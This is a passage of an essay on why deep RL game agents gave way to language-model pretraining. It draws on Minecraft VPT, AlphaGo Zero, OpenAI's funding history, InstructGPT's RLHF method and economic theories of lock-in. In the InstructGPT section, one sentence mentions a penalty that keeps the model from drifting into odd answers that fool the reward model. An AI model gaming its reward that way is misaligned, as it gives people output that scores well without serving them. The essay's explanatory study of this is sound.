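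Karpathy, who worked on the web-page part of Universe, gives a different explanation in his 2025 interview with Patel. He had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and wanted an agent that could do work such as an accountant's. He thinks that attempt came far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never completes a task on a web page, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. In his view, the agent first needed the representations of words and images that a network learns in pretraining. The computer-using agents of 2025 start from language models for this reason.

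Karpathy was speaking nine years later, with hindsight, but the launch announcement contains some evidence for his view. OpenAI reported that RL agents had trouble with exploration on some of the browser tasks, and that agents imitating human demonstrations could solve them. Both kinds of agent used the same software, so software faults cannot explain the difference. However, OpenAI did not name the tasks or give success rates.

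Karpathy's 2025 interview is compatible with an older comment that seems to contradict it, if he used "representation" in two senses. In the older comment, which Irpan quotes, Karpathy wrote while still at OpenAI that RL was held back mainly by "credit assignment / supervision bitrate" and not by a lack of powerful representations. Credit assignment means working out which of many actions earned a reward. He was advising someone that a more elaborate network design would not help, whereas in 2025 he was talking about what a network has already learned. A reward that carries few bits is a poor way to learn what a button or a date is, so an agent has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

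Universe therefore suggests that the choice of tasks was not the whole problem. OpenAI gave agents useful tasks, and those that started from scratch made little progress, though the software faults may be part of the reason.

### Minecraft from two starting points

OpenAI's later work on Minecraft was a cleaner test because it kept the task fixed and changed the agents' starting point. Minecraft players gather materials and turn them into tools, which they use to gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave agents the same screen, mouse and keyboard that people use, at 20 actions per second.

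The web has a great deal of Minecraft video, but videos don't record which keys the player pressed. The team got around this in four steps:

1. Contractors played for 1,962 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements.
2. The team trained a network to work out the player's action at any moment from the frames before and after it. On recordings it had not seen, the network got 90.6% of keypresses right.
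3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of video from the web.
4. The team trained another network to predict each action from the earlier frames alone.

The last step is pretraining on actions instead of words, with the same negative-logarithm score. The resulting network could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals. It also made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

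The team then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes. The shaped reward gave agents points for intermediate items as well as the final one, including 1/8 of a point for each of the first eight logs, 4 points for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. The rewards for items that come before diamonds total 24 points.

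| Start of RL training | Reward per game | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Close to 0 | A few sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Pretrained on web video | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on videos of early play | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Skilled people with the same goal and time limit did so in 57% and 15% of games, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12%.

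The agent with random weights got nowhere because it was extremely unlikely to collect even one log by chance. Collecting a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. A policy that presses it at random half the time has a 1 in 2^60 chance of doing so, or about 1 in 10^18. At 20 actions per second, it would need about 3.7 billion years on average to succeed once. If pretraining raised the probability of attacking to 0.9 when the policy faces a tree, the chance would rise to 0.9^60, or about 1 in 560, and RL would have successes to reinforce.

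RL can also destroy what pretraining has taught. While an agent learns to chop wood, it may forget how to use a furnace, because it hasn't yet reached the point where furnaces earn rewards. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

ρ Σ π₀ log(π₀ / π)

where π₀ is the pretrained policy's probability for an action, π is the current policy's, and the sum runs over the possible actions. If the pretrained policy attacks with probability 0.9 and the current one with 0.5, the sum is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The factor ρ started at 0.2 and shrank a little after each round of training, so that the agent could eventually depart from human habits. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

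This is the strongest evidence that the agents' starting point held them back, but it has limits. The team ran each version only once, which is a concern given the findings of Henderson and colleagues, although a gap between almost nothing and 25 points is unlikely to be luck. The comparison also leaves out the computing used for pretraining. The largest pretrained network took nine days on 720 graphics chips, while an RL run took six days on 80 chips, plus more than 56,000 ordinary processors to run the game. The pretraining was on Minecraft itself, so the experiment shows the value of relevant human behaviour rather than of text.

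StarCraft II is a second case. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind had already used the same kind of penalty to keep their AlphaStar agents close to human play. When they left human data out of their smaller test setup, the agents were far weaker. StarCraft has a fast enough simulator and a clear winner, but an agent acting at random among 10^26 possible actions is unlikely to find a sensible plan for building an army.

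### When agents did without human data

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence to the contrary, because it outplayed both earlier versions of AlphaGo and a network with the same architecture trained on human games. Human games can give an agent a good start, but copying them can limit how well it eventually plays.

Two features of Go make up for the lack of human data. Every game ends with a winner, so even random play produces a clear result. Self-play also keeps the players evenly matched, so each player's chance of winning stays near 50% and each result carries close to the maximum of one bit of information. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent playing at random almost never reaches the first reward.

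Tree search gives the network much more to learn from than the game's result. For every position, it provides a target with a probability for each of up to 362 moves, counting the pass. Such a target can carry up to log₂ 362, or 8.5 bits, about half the ceiling for a token of text. AlphaGo Zero used an exact simulator and a great deal of computation to turn the rules of Go into a dense training signal, so it learned from far more than one win or loss per game.

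OpenAI Five also learned without human games, but it had a shaped reward and some scripted decisions. This may be why it needed no human examples, while the StarCraft II agent benefited so much from them. The two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

DreamerV3, an agent whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human data, whereas RL from scratch could not reliably collect wood in the OpenAI experiment. But DreamerV3 played with simplified controls, in which a single command crafts an item, and received a reward for each milestone on the way to a diamond. Baker and colleagues had noted that earlier agents that found diamonds, in about 0.1% of games, also relied on simplified controls.

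DreamerV3 also learned differently, by training a model to predict what it would see and what reward it would get, then practising on that model's predictions. Its network therefore received a prediction error at every step, as a language model does, although the data came from its own play. DreamerV3 shows that agents can do without human data in a harder world than Go. It also suggests that part of pretraining's advantage comes from prediction, whether or not people produced the data.

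These cases suggest that human data matters most when random behaviour hardly ever earns a reward and the agent cannot easily search ahead, as in Minecraft with ordinary controls and most work on web pages. It matters much less when a simulator is fast and exact and every attempt ends in a clear result, as in Go. Most useful work is closer to Minecraft than to Go in these respects. Developers chose games partly because agents could succeed at them by learning from scratch.

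### Could more money have closed the gap?

Spending more on the same method would have helped little where rewards were hardest to find. OpenAI's Minecraft agents played about 1.4 million ten-minute games per run, or 27 years of play. A budget a thousand times larger would have bought 27,000 years, a tiny fraction of 3.7 billion. In 2018, Irpan doubted that hardware would solve everything, though he expected faster machines to make inefficient learning matter less.

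Money could have helped more with generalisation. The Procgen results suggest that a laboratory could have given agents broader skills by paying for larger networks and thousands of varied levels. This requires a program that can generate the levels and score the agent on them. Such programs exist for platform games, but in 2016 nobody had one that could produce endless office tasks and judge how well an agent had done them.

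A larger budget also may not have helped every kind of RL. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* points out that most of RL's practical successes come from on-policy methods, which learn from fresh experience gathered by the current policy. DQN is off-policy, so it can reuse old experience. If only on-policy methods scale well, developers have to keep generating new experience throughout training, which is practical in a fast simulator but slow or expensive almost everywhere else.

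DeepMind could have afforded the recordings of human play that the Minecraft agents lacked. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording as much play as they took from the web would have cost millions of dollars, but that about $2,000 worth of recordings would have been enough for their own method. Either sum would have been a small part of DeepMind's yearly spending. Learning from human data before RL was also a known idea. The original AlphaGo had learned from human games first, and in February 2018 Irpan listed using RL only as a fine-tuning step among the field's plausible futures.

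The leading laboratories could therefore have afforded to give their agents a better start by buying recordings of human play. But an agent trained on Minecraft recordings learns to play only Minecraft, and buying data one game at a time would have left each agent as narrow as before. Only the web held enough varied data to match the breadth of GPT-3, so extra money would have closed the gap only if the laboratories had spent it on pretraining.

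## Why did the money not hold the laboratories to agents?

OpenAI and DeepMind eventually spent their money on pretraining. Most of what they had bought for agents was also useful for language models, so neither had to write off much. But they switched for different reasons, and OpenAI did so earlier.

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable mission, and several founders testified in 2026. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits. Before the trial, OpenAI (2024) published some of the founders' emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI picked emails that helped its case, so the selection may be one-sided. But the founders wrote them years before the dispute, when nobody knew which approach would win.

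### A game that needed a bigger computer

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. His main example was Dota 2, where each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a version with one player on each side and very small networks. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many graphics chips within two months, and Musk agreed that computing power should not be a constraint.

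A month later Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build general AI. He wanted these computers mainly for agents, because he expected researchers to discover the right algorithm by running agents against each other in simulation.

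Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told the court how the Dota project had encouraged this thinking. According to Lopatto and Lawler's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge, he said that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good. The team expected the gains to run out, but they never did. Brockman did not explain what "twice as good" meant, so this was an impression from one game, much less precise than the scaling laws for text.

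On 11 August 2017 the bot beat a leading professional, Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, in a one-against-one match. Musk emailed the others that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step, writing, "This is the triggering event." According to the Associated Press, Altman testified that right after the win Musk wanted to find a way to raise far more capital. Sutskever testified that the victory started the discussion about creating a for-profit company, and he summed up the lesson as "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer".

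Sutskever's requests for computing power came one and two months before the match, although the testimony makes it sound as if the match showed the founders that they needed it. The win more likely turned a technical request into a decision about how to raise money. It also gave OpenAI a result to show. In January 2018, five months before GPT-1, Brockman told Musk that the past five years had produced two major demonstrations of working systems, AlphaZero and the Dota bot, and that these had validated self-play as a path to general AI.

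Dota also brought in outside help. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, cited in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, Musk phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing for the project, and Nadella agreed. Gabe Newell, whose company publishes Dota 2, gave OpenAI over $20 million, although PC Gamer does not connect the gift to the game.

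### The money arrives as the plan changes

Talks about the for-profit company broke down in September 2017 over how much control Musk would have, and he left OpenAI's board the following February. In December 2018, Altman wrote to him that OpenAI planned one last Dota tournament, after which it would "call model-free RL complete". Model-free RL, which includes DQN and PPO, learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict how the world will respond to them. Altman said some of the team would then try Dota again with an agent that did learn to make such predictions, and he promised new demonstrations with the robot hand.

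He added that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to have short stories and a good dialogue bot the next year. He was also arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI was still committed to agents, which took up more of the email than language did, but it regarded its largest agent project as nearly finished. A game has a clear end point, so winning it frees people and computers for other work.

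OpenAI's language research had continued without much encouragement from Musk. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Another account of the testimony, *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, identifies the researcher who showed Musk the system as Alec Radford, later the first author of the GPT-1 paper. Brockman was testifying for the defense in Musk's lawsuit. If his account is accurate, a funder's low opinion did not stop the work, perhaps because it cost so little.

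In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money, and in July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, as Fortune (2019) reported. In return, OpenAI agreed to license some of its technology to Microsoft and to train and run its models on Microsoft's cloud service, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims.

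Those terms tied OpenAI to a supplier of computing and left it free to choose what to train. Less than a year later it published GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues had trained on a cluster provided by Microsoft. The founders had first sought large amounts of capital for agents competing in simulations, but some of what they raised paid for language models. How much is unclear, because OpenAI has not published how it spent Microsoft's billion dollars. The evidence also does not show that Microsoft invested because of Dota, since GPT-2 had come out by then too.

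### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

The robot hand was less useful for language research. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the robotics team, said on a podcast in 2021 that he had disbanded the team. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had made the decision in October 2020, a year after presenting the hand that solved a Rubik's cube.

Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. He explains in the Weights & Biases podcast *What could make AI conscious?* that the team had expected to get very far with RL and data the robots generated themselves. He had since come to believe that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no body of data comparable to the text used for GPT-3. The factor of 100 was a figure of speech, since he cited no measurement. But he was explaining why he had closed his own team, which makes him a more credible witness than an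 outside critic of robotics.

Zaremba had also considered pretraining on video. A word conveys a lot of information in a few bits, but a few frames of video contain hundreds of thousands of pixels, so he estimated that a video model would need orders of magnitude more computing. It might be too large to control a robot in real time. If he were starting a robotics company, he would pay people to operate the robots, record a million examples and train a model to imitate them. He thought researchers were so excited about RL that they neglected this sort of learning.

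An OpenAI spokesperson gave a slightly different explanation, saying that other approaches, such as RL with human feedback, had led to faster progress in its RL research. By this account, OpenAI had moved its RL work to tasks that started from a pretrained model. VentureBeat suggested that money also played a part, because robotics is expensive and GPT-3 already had paying users. These explanations are compatible, and Zaremba's account doesn't show how much each contributed.

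### DeepMind's slower turn

DeepMind was more firmly committed to RL. In 2021 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues argued that maximising reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. According to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering. Critics think this attitude led DeepMind to underestimate scaling around 2019 and fall behind.

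DeepMind was willing to run large experiments. AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft agent, used far more compute than GPT-2, so the mistake, if it was one, lay in what DeepMind chose to scale up. It also caught up quickly in language research. Gopher was larger than GPT-3, and with Chinchilla DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on how to scale. In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla and trained on human ratings, much the same method as ChatGPT's. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public while Sparrow remained a research project, so by then DeepMind was behind more in products than in research.

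Mallaby portrays Hassabis as a scientist who values knowledge for its own sake, and who sold DeepMind to Google mainly because Google could promise enough computing power. One result of these priorities was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and is not an agent, so DeepMind's biggest scientific success was already a departure from game-playing. Hassabis was also wary of releasing AI quickly, and in January 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, he publicly warned against moving fast and breaking things.

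Competition soon ended that caution. About five months after ChatGPT took off, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined laboratory built Gemini, a family of models pretrained on text, images and other data. In June 2023 Hassabis said Gemini would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with the abilities of language models, presenting it as a continuation of DeepMind's work on agents.

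DeepMind's case suggests that beliefs can delay a change of approach even when the equipment would allow it. The same parent company funded both the StarCraft agent and Gemini, and supplied its own TPU chips to train them. When Google decided that language models were urgent, DeepMind's past spending on games did little to slow the change.

### What could move and what could not

The chips were the most obviously reusable asset. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, whether the network plays Go or predicts text. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics chips from Google Brain for AlphaGo, and that heavy use by Brain apparently reduced DeepMind's quota. This was a competitor's estimate, based partly on hearsay. If it is right, Google's laboratories were already sharing chips that could be used for either approach.

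Some of the computing used to train agents was less useful for language models. PC Gamer gives OpenAI's figures for Dota in 2018 as 256 graphics chips and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, or 500 cores per chip. The cores mainly ran copies of the game, which training a language model does not require. But OpenAI rented much of its computing, so it could stop paying for the cores when it no longer needed them.

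Researchers could also move from agents to language models. Radford co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI's Dota agent, and published GPT-1 eleven months later. John Schulman, first author on the PPO paper, and Peter Welinder, who had worked on the robot hand, later helped train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

The work on software for agents was probably only partly useful for language models. Berner and colleagues built a training system for Dota that could keep thousands of graphics chips working together for months, and OpenAI also used it for the robot hand. The parts that collected games did not help with text, but the experience of running such a large system probably did. None of the participants quoted here says how much of the code OpenAI reused.

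The habit of scaling up may have mattered more than the code. Zaremba recalls that some people at OpenAI had thought RL might be a dead end, and that it was a big surprise when existing methods worked extremely well on Dota at a large enough scale. Belief in scaling also had other sources. In July 2017 Sutskever also cited large image-recognition experiments at Google and Facebook, and Zaremba gives some credit to safety researchers who were trying to forecast what it would take to build general AI.

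The work specific to each game was much harder to reuse. Researchers training a language model had no use for a reward of 0.006 points per unit of gold, a hand-written rule for Dota's courier or a simulated cube with adjustable friction. Zaremba thought the Dota project had involved more of this work than was ideal. For a laboratory that wanted general AI, the money spent on it was largely a sunk cost.

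### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

PPO is the best-documented example of an algorithm that moved from agents to language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. On each task, the untrained policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with a clipping limit of 0.2, which OpenAI later used for Dota. Without any limit on the size of updates, the average was −0.39, lower than the untrained policy's score.

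PPO was less clearly superior on 49 Atari games. It learned fastest on 30 games, against 18 for its rival ACER, but ACER had the better final score on 28 games and PPO on only 19. However, PPO was much simpler. It needs a network that assigns probabilities to actions, and a score for what the network does. A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so developers can treat tokens as actions, but GPT-3 had no score for its output.

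Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, obtained one from people's judgements. Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, had helped to develop this method, RL from human feedback, on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Applied to GPT-3, it had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
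2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give an answer a score.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 further prompts without any human ratings.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ and the other a score of r₂, its loss is

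−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))]

The part in brackets is the probability it assigns to the human's choice. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Ranking nine answers produces 36 such pairs, which makes efficient use of a contractor's time.

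The third stage resembles a very short game. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer, gets a reward and starts again with a new prompt. The quantity it maximises is

r − β log(π / π₀)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the current model gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it before RL. The last term is the kind of penalty that kept AlphaStar and the Minecraft agents close to human play. Suppose RL has made an answer 1,000 times more likely and β is 0.02. The penalty is then 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14 points. It discourages the model from drifting into odd answers that happen to fool the reward model.

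RL made the model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team reduced the damage by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the RL updates, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. Other contractors, who had provided no training data, had similar preferences.

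These are judgements of how well an answer suits a request, and they don't mean that the small model knew as much as the large one. On a test of truthfulness, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. RL produced only part of the improvement. Contractors already preferred the model fine-tuned on written answers over GPT-3 prompted with examples, and the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat that fine-tuned model in about 73% of comparisons.

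The RL run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. It used an algorithm that OpenAI had developed for simulated robots and games to improve a language model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, more of this training was a better investment than a larger model.

### When money would have been harder to move

OpenAI and DeepMind could change course partly because they wanted general AI and treated games as a way to get there. Neither had customers who depended on a StarCraft player, and their funders were paying for researchers and computers that could work on almost anything. Most of what gave them their lead in agents was therefore just as useful for language-model pretraining.

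Zaremba said he still believed in the robotics team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued the work if it had been a robotics company. Such a company would have had robots, specialised staff and perhaps customers that were worth much less in any other business. The two laboratories' easy switch is therefore weak evidence about firms whose equipment and income depend on a single approach.

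## What do theories of lock-in predict, and does this case refute them?

Theories of lock-in describe firms such as a robotics company whose machines are useful for nothing else. They start from increasing returns, which means that an approach becomes more attractive as more people adopt or fund it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railway track, where a gauge is worth more to a railway if its neighbours use the same one. If these returns are strong enough, an approach that gets ahead by luck can stay ahead of a better rival. The game-playing agents lost despite a lead in computing power and staff, but whether this is a counterexample depends on how large a lead the theory requires.

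### How a lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half of them, type R, would prefer A if nobody had adopted either technology yet. The other half, type S, would prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology better for later adopters.

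| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r n_A | b_R + r n_B |
| S | a_S + s n_A | b_S + s n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. The a and b terms are what each technology is worth before anyone has adopted it, and r and s are what each earlier adoption adds. An S adopter gives up B, the technology they would otherwise prefer, when A offers more:

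a_S + s n_A > b_S + s n_B

Rearranging gives the lead that A needs:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

The required lead is the quality gap divided by the returns from each adoption. Likewise, R adopters choose B over A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r. Until one of these limits is crossed, A's lead rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. After that, everyone chooses the leader, so its lead only grows.

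In this example, A is agents, B is pretraining, and the numbers are invented. Agents are worth 10 points to a laboratory of type S at the start, and each earlier adoption adds 0.5 points. Forty projects have already chosen agents and ten have chosen pretraining, so agents lead by 30 projects.

| | Small quality gap | Large quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining's worth at the start | 12 | 60 |
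| Lead that agents must exceed | 2 / 0.5 = 4 | 50 / 0.5 = 100 |
| Payoff from agents now | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Payoff from pretraining now | 12 + 5 = 17 | 60 + 5 = 65 |
| The laboratory's choice | Agents | Pretraining |

The same lead settles the contest when the gap is small and fails to settle it when the gap is large.

A lead can still help without being decisive. Suppose the R laboratories prefer agents by 2 points, so they give up on agents once pretraining is 5 adoptions ahead. With the large gap, agents win only if they get 101 adoptions ahead before pretraining gets 5 ahead. From a level start, their chance of winning is 5 / (5 + 101), or about 5%. If they start 30 adoptions ahead, it is 35 / 106, or about 33%. With the small gap, a level start would give each side an even chance, and a lead of 30 would make agents certain to win.

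Arthur concludes that nobody can predict the winner from the merits of the technologies alone, and that the winner may be the worse one. Small subsidies to the loser don't help after lock-in because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. Arthur assumes that the returns from adoption never run out. If they do, both technologies can survive. He also assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology, which fits OpenAI and DeepMind poorly.

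### Keyboards and reactors

The economic historian Paul David gave the theory its most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The American inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its moving parts would jam less often. Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival machines had different mechanisms that did not require the layout. One rival keyboard had the letters DHIATENSOR in its main row, enough to write over 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

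David attributes this to the spread of touch typing. Typists' skills had to match the machines, so each layout became more useful as more people learned it. Retraining a typist was also expensive, while changing a machine's keys was becoming cheap. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists.

The claim that this did any harm rests on a comparison with a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed paid for retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) reports that the Navy study measured the Dvorak group's progress from its first test to its last, but averaged the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first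 four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

A later government study gave the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than ten similar typists who had extra training on QWERTY. The groups were small, but the test was much fairer than the Navy's.

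Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations to support the view that particular historical circumstances strongly influenced QWERTY's course. QWERTY may still be a good layout, because those circumstances may have favored it over others of similar merit. Lock-in does the least harm when the options are this close, and in Arthur's model it also happens most easily then, because a small lead is enough to outweigh a small difference in quality.

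Lock-in does more harm when the technology that is better in the long run starts out worse and improves faster. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* discusses an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 points from A and 4 from B, but B becomes better once it has more than 30 adopters. People who consider only their own immediate payoff always choose A.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply that choosing A is a mistake only if someone knows about B's potential at the time. Anyone who knows has a reason to buy rights to B, subsidise the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. Avoidable harmful lock-in therefore requires an odd combination, in which some people know enough to choose correctly but fail to profit from it, while adopters know almost nothing beyond their next payoff. Without such knowledge, people may later regret a choice that was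 sensible when they made it. By this standard, funding agents in 2016 would not have been an avoidable error even if agents had kept their lead for another decade, because nobody had yet shown what pretraining could do.

Some experimental evidence supports this reply. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets and found no examples of participants staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

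Nuclear power may be a better example of harmful lock-in than the keyboard. Most reactors use ordinary water, called light water, as coolant. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. It endorses Robin Cowan's 1990 study, which attributes the success of light water largely to factors outside the technology. Early military demand gave light water a lead, though the design was less suitable for civilian use. Cowan later added that experience with a technology reduces uncertainty about it, which gives cautious buyers another reason to choose one that others have tried. But no one knows how well gas-cooled reactors would have performed with equal development, so it is uncertain whether the choice of light water caused a loss, and how large any loss was.

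### Chips as a source of increasing returns

Computer chips can lock in AI methods much as trained typists helped lock in QWERTY. Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on methods that already have many users, which makes those methods cheaper and attracts more users.

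One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, designed to correct weaknesses in image-recognition networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the graphics chips and TPUs that suit mainstream networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. If designers tune chips to the Transformer, alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, may lack efficient hardware even if they would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic, because researchers can write algorithms for chips still in development and so help create a market for them.

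This sort of lottery did not favour the agents. Both approaches could use the same chips, but agents also needed many ordinary processors to run their games. Pretraining may therefore have benefited more from the development of graphics chips, much of which was paid for by video-game players and does not appear in any research budget. Nobody has measured this advantage. If it was substantial, the agents' lead in total investment was smaller than their lead in research spending.

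### Lock-in at the level of the whole field

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether AI research was becoming less varied. They applied a topic model, which infers papers' subjects from their words, to a large collection of AI preprints. They then measured the diversity of subjects in several ways and compared papers with private-sector authors to the rest.

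They found that the diversity of research had stagnated in recent years, although the amount of research was growing quickly. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Companies tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

These measurements fit the early stages of lock-in as Arthur and David describe it, in which a successful design attracts researchers and investors and crowds out alternatives. But Klinger and colleagues did not study whether anyone will regret the result, and stagnation is not decline. Their survey of economic theory suggests a weakness in Liebowitz and Margolis's reply. The benefits of maintaining an alternative are spread over the whole field, so no single company can collect enough of them to justify paying for it. There may be no owner who could profit from subsidising a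 neglected approach, particularly if the approach consists of published ideas that anyone can use.

The agents of 2016 and the language models of 2020 both used deep learning, with the same way of adjusting weights and similar chips. The shift from one to the other is therefore only weak evidence about whether deep learning as a whole is locked in. Similarly, drivers who switched between makes of petrol car did not weaken petrol's dominance over steam.

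### Why the agents' lead did not hold

Applying Arthur's model to the agents requires deciding what counts as an adoption. If each project counts once, the agents may not have been ahead, because there were many more language projects. Most of those did not use pretraining, so this count does not give pretraining a lead either. The agents' advantage was the size of a few projects, which is a weak lead if returns come from many separate groups using and improving a method.

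Even if the agents did have a lead in the relevant sense, it could have failed to produce lock-in because the returns from adoption were weak or because the quality gap was large. The outcome alone doesn't show which reason applies, because the lead needed for lock-in depends only on the ratio of the gap to the returns. A gap of 50 points with returns of 0.5 points per adoption requires a lead of more than 100 adoptions, and so does a gap of 2 points with returns of 0.02.

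Investment in deep reinforcement learning had strong returns if each agent made the next one cheaper or better. Some of that happened, since OpenAI reused its Dota training system for the robot hand. But networks and rewards made for one game were little use in another, so the returns look modest, at least across different tasks.

The quality gap is the difference that remains between the two approaches when they have equal resources. OpenAI's Minecraft experiment comes closest to a fair test and suggests a large gap, but it did not count the resources used for pretraining. GPT-1 set records with few resources, which also suggests that pretraining was valuable to a laboratory before many others had adopted it. But those records were in language, where the agents were not competing.

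Investment that can move from one approach to the other weakens lock-in in a different way. Suppose a share k of the benefit from each adoption also goes to the rival technology, because both can use the same chips and staff. An S adopter then gives up B only if

a_S + s (n_A + k n_B) > b_S + s (n_B + k n_A)

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / [s (1 − k)]

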